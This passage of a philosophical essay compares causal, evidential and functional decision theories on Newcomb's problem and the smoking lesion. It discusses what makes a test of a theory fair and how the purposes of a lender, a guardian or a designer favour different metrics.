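Greene examines three other philosophers who tie rationality to success and have also had trouble choosing a time. David Gauthier proposed that an agent should follow a plan if adopting it at some earlier time would have maximised expected utility. He didn't say which time, and the plan is to take one box if that time is before the prediction but both boxes if it is after. Edward McClennen used the time when the agent actually resolved on a plan. His agent takes both boxes if she hears about the game only after the prediction, because she had no chance to resolve beforehand to take one.

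Christopher Meacham's agent follows the strategy she would have chosen on her initial beliefs, before receiving any evidence. Meacham left open whether to link strategies to outcomes by causation or by evidence. Greene argues that the link must be causal, because otherwise she would abstain in the smoking lesion. But an agent with no evidence doesn't know the date, so she can't tell whether the prediction has already happened. If *t* is her probability that it is still to come, a 99% accurate predictor makes one-boxing the better strategy when

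980,000*t* > 1,000, so *t* > 0.00102

Greene doubts that her initial beliefs give *t* any definite value. He thinks functional decision theory might avoid the problem because it doesn't refer to causes or dates, but he doesn't endorse it.

### What counts as a fair test

It's easy to invent problems that make any theory look bad. Schwarz imagines a dinner where guests known to endorse CDT choose from a five-star menu, while those known to endorse EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT followers eat better, but this is no evidence for CDT.

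Greene requires that a test's rewards not depend on which theory the agent uses. If someone poisoned everybody who took a flu treatment, that wouldn't show the treatment was ineffective. Likewise, a demon who kills followers of CDT is no objection to CDT. Newcomb's problem meets this requirement, because the predictor responds only to the choice she expects the agent to make. Greene also requires that the agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited ability to calculate.

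These conditions still admit problems designed to favour a particular theory. The forum post *How can we compare decision theories?* describes how to make one by finding a problem where two theories recommend different acts, simulating people in it, and rewarding those who choose the favoured act. For example, a benefactor simulates each person in Newcomb's problem. She puts $1,000,000 in a left-hand envelope if the simulated person takes both boxes and leaves it empty if they take one. The right-hand envelope always contains $1,000, and each person may take one envelope. A CDT follower gets $1,000,000 and an EDT follower gets $1,000. If everyone also plays Newcomb's problem once, CDT followers average $1,011,000 in total and EDT followers $991,000.

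The post concludes that one theory can be better than another only for a certain class of problems. Commenters replied that people who lose to such a scheme lack information, and that anyone who knew what the simulation was for would have taken it into account. One also thought Newcomb's predictor much less peculiar than she seems, since people constantly treat each other according to how they expect them to act. Greene suspects that no theory does best in every appropriate test.

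Yudkowsky and Soares use a stricter condition, which rules out the envelopes. They say a problem is fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do in that problem, and the agent's beliefs are accurate. They claim that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in all fair problems.

Schwarz objects that "depends" could mean several things. An evidentialist would count evidential dependence, and EDT often does better than FDT on that reading. A causalist would call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the player can't affect. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT agents get more in the long run in many fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

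His objection works best against the claim that FDT wins by everyone's standards, but it doesn't show that the definition is wrong. A person may have good reasons to care most about problems where others respond to how that person would behave, but causalists and evidentialists would need to hear those reasons before accepting the ranking.

### Choosing a metric for a purpose

*Decision Theory Anti-realism* suggests that we choose a metric according to what we want to achieve. This works well for people who have an interest in the game but aren't playing it.

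Suppose a lender watches people choose in Newcomb's problem and wants to know who will be able to repay $5,000 after opening the boxes. He should lend only to one-boxers, because 99% of them will have the million, while 99% of two-boxers will have only $1,000. The evidential metric is calculated from the same conditional probabilities. For the same reason, an insurer in the smoking lesion should charge smokers more, even though she knows that smoking is harmless.

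Suppose a guardian takes over the choice after the predictor has filled the boxes, and the predictor didn't expect this. The guardian's choice is no evidence about the forecast, so she should take both boxes and gain the extra $1,000. In the lesion problem, a guardian who forbade smoking would take away a pleasure without preventing cancer. The causal metric is therefore the right one for a guardian's purpose.

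A designer who builds the player before the prediction should use the updateless metric. Sjölander's official, who imposes a theory on a whole population, is in a similar position.

Followers of CDT and EDT can agree about all of these people. None of them has to decide whether a choice is worth making because it is evidence of a million, even though it doesn't put the money in the box. The lender isn't trying to change what is in the box, and the guardian's choice isn't evidence of what is there. The designer acts early enough to affect the forecast.

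The player does have to decide which metric to use. She wants to leave with as much money as possible, which causalists and evidentialists both understand, but they disagree about which choice serves that purpose. She could judge her options as the lender would and take one box because people who do so are usually rich. She could reason like the guardian and take both because the contents are already fixed. Or she could follow the plan that a designer would have given her. Each of these approaches is a decision theory, so she can't use her purpose to choose among them without first deciding which theory is right.

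Clifton and his co-author don't think we should give up at this point. They compare decision theory to ethics, where people can argue about which principles are most convincing even if no fact settles the matter. Such principles, which they call non-pragmatic, don't get their support from past success. One commenter objected that people would abandon any such principle if it kept leading them to wrong conclusions, so its support must come from its record. But the post addresses this problem for Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. We can't expect the razor to keep working because it has worked so far unless we already prefer the simpler hypothesis that it won't suddenly stop.

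A causalist principle for the player would be that she should never choose an act when she knows that some identifiable alternative would leave her better off. An evidentialist could answer that she should never choose an act when she would be happier to learn that she had chosen another. Cases such as John's red lights or the seller's two boxes can make one of these principles look less attractive by showing what she would do if she followed it, which people can judge without first agreeing on a score.
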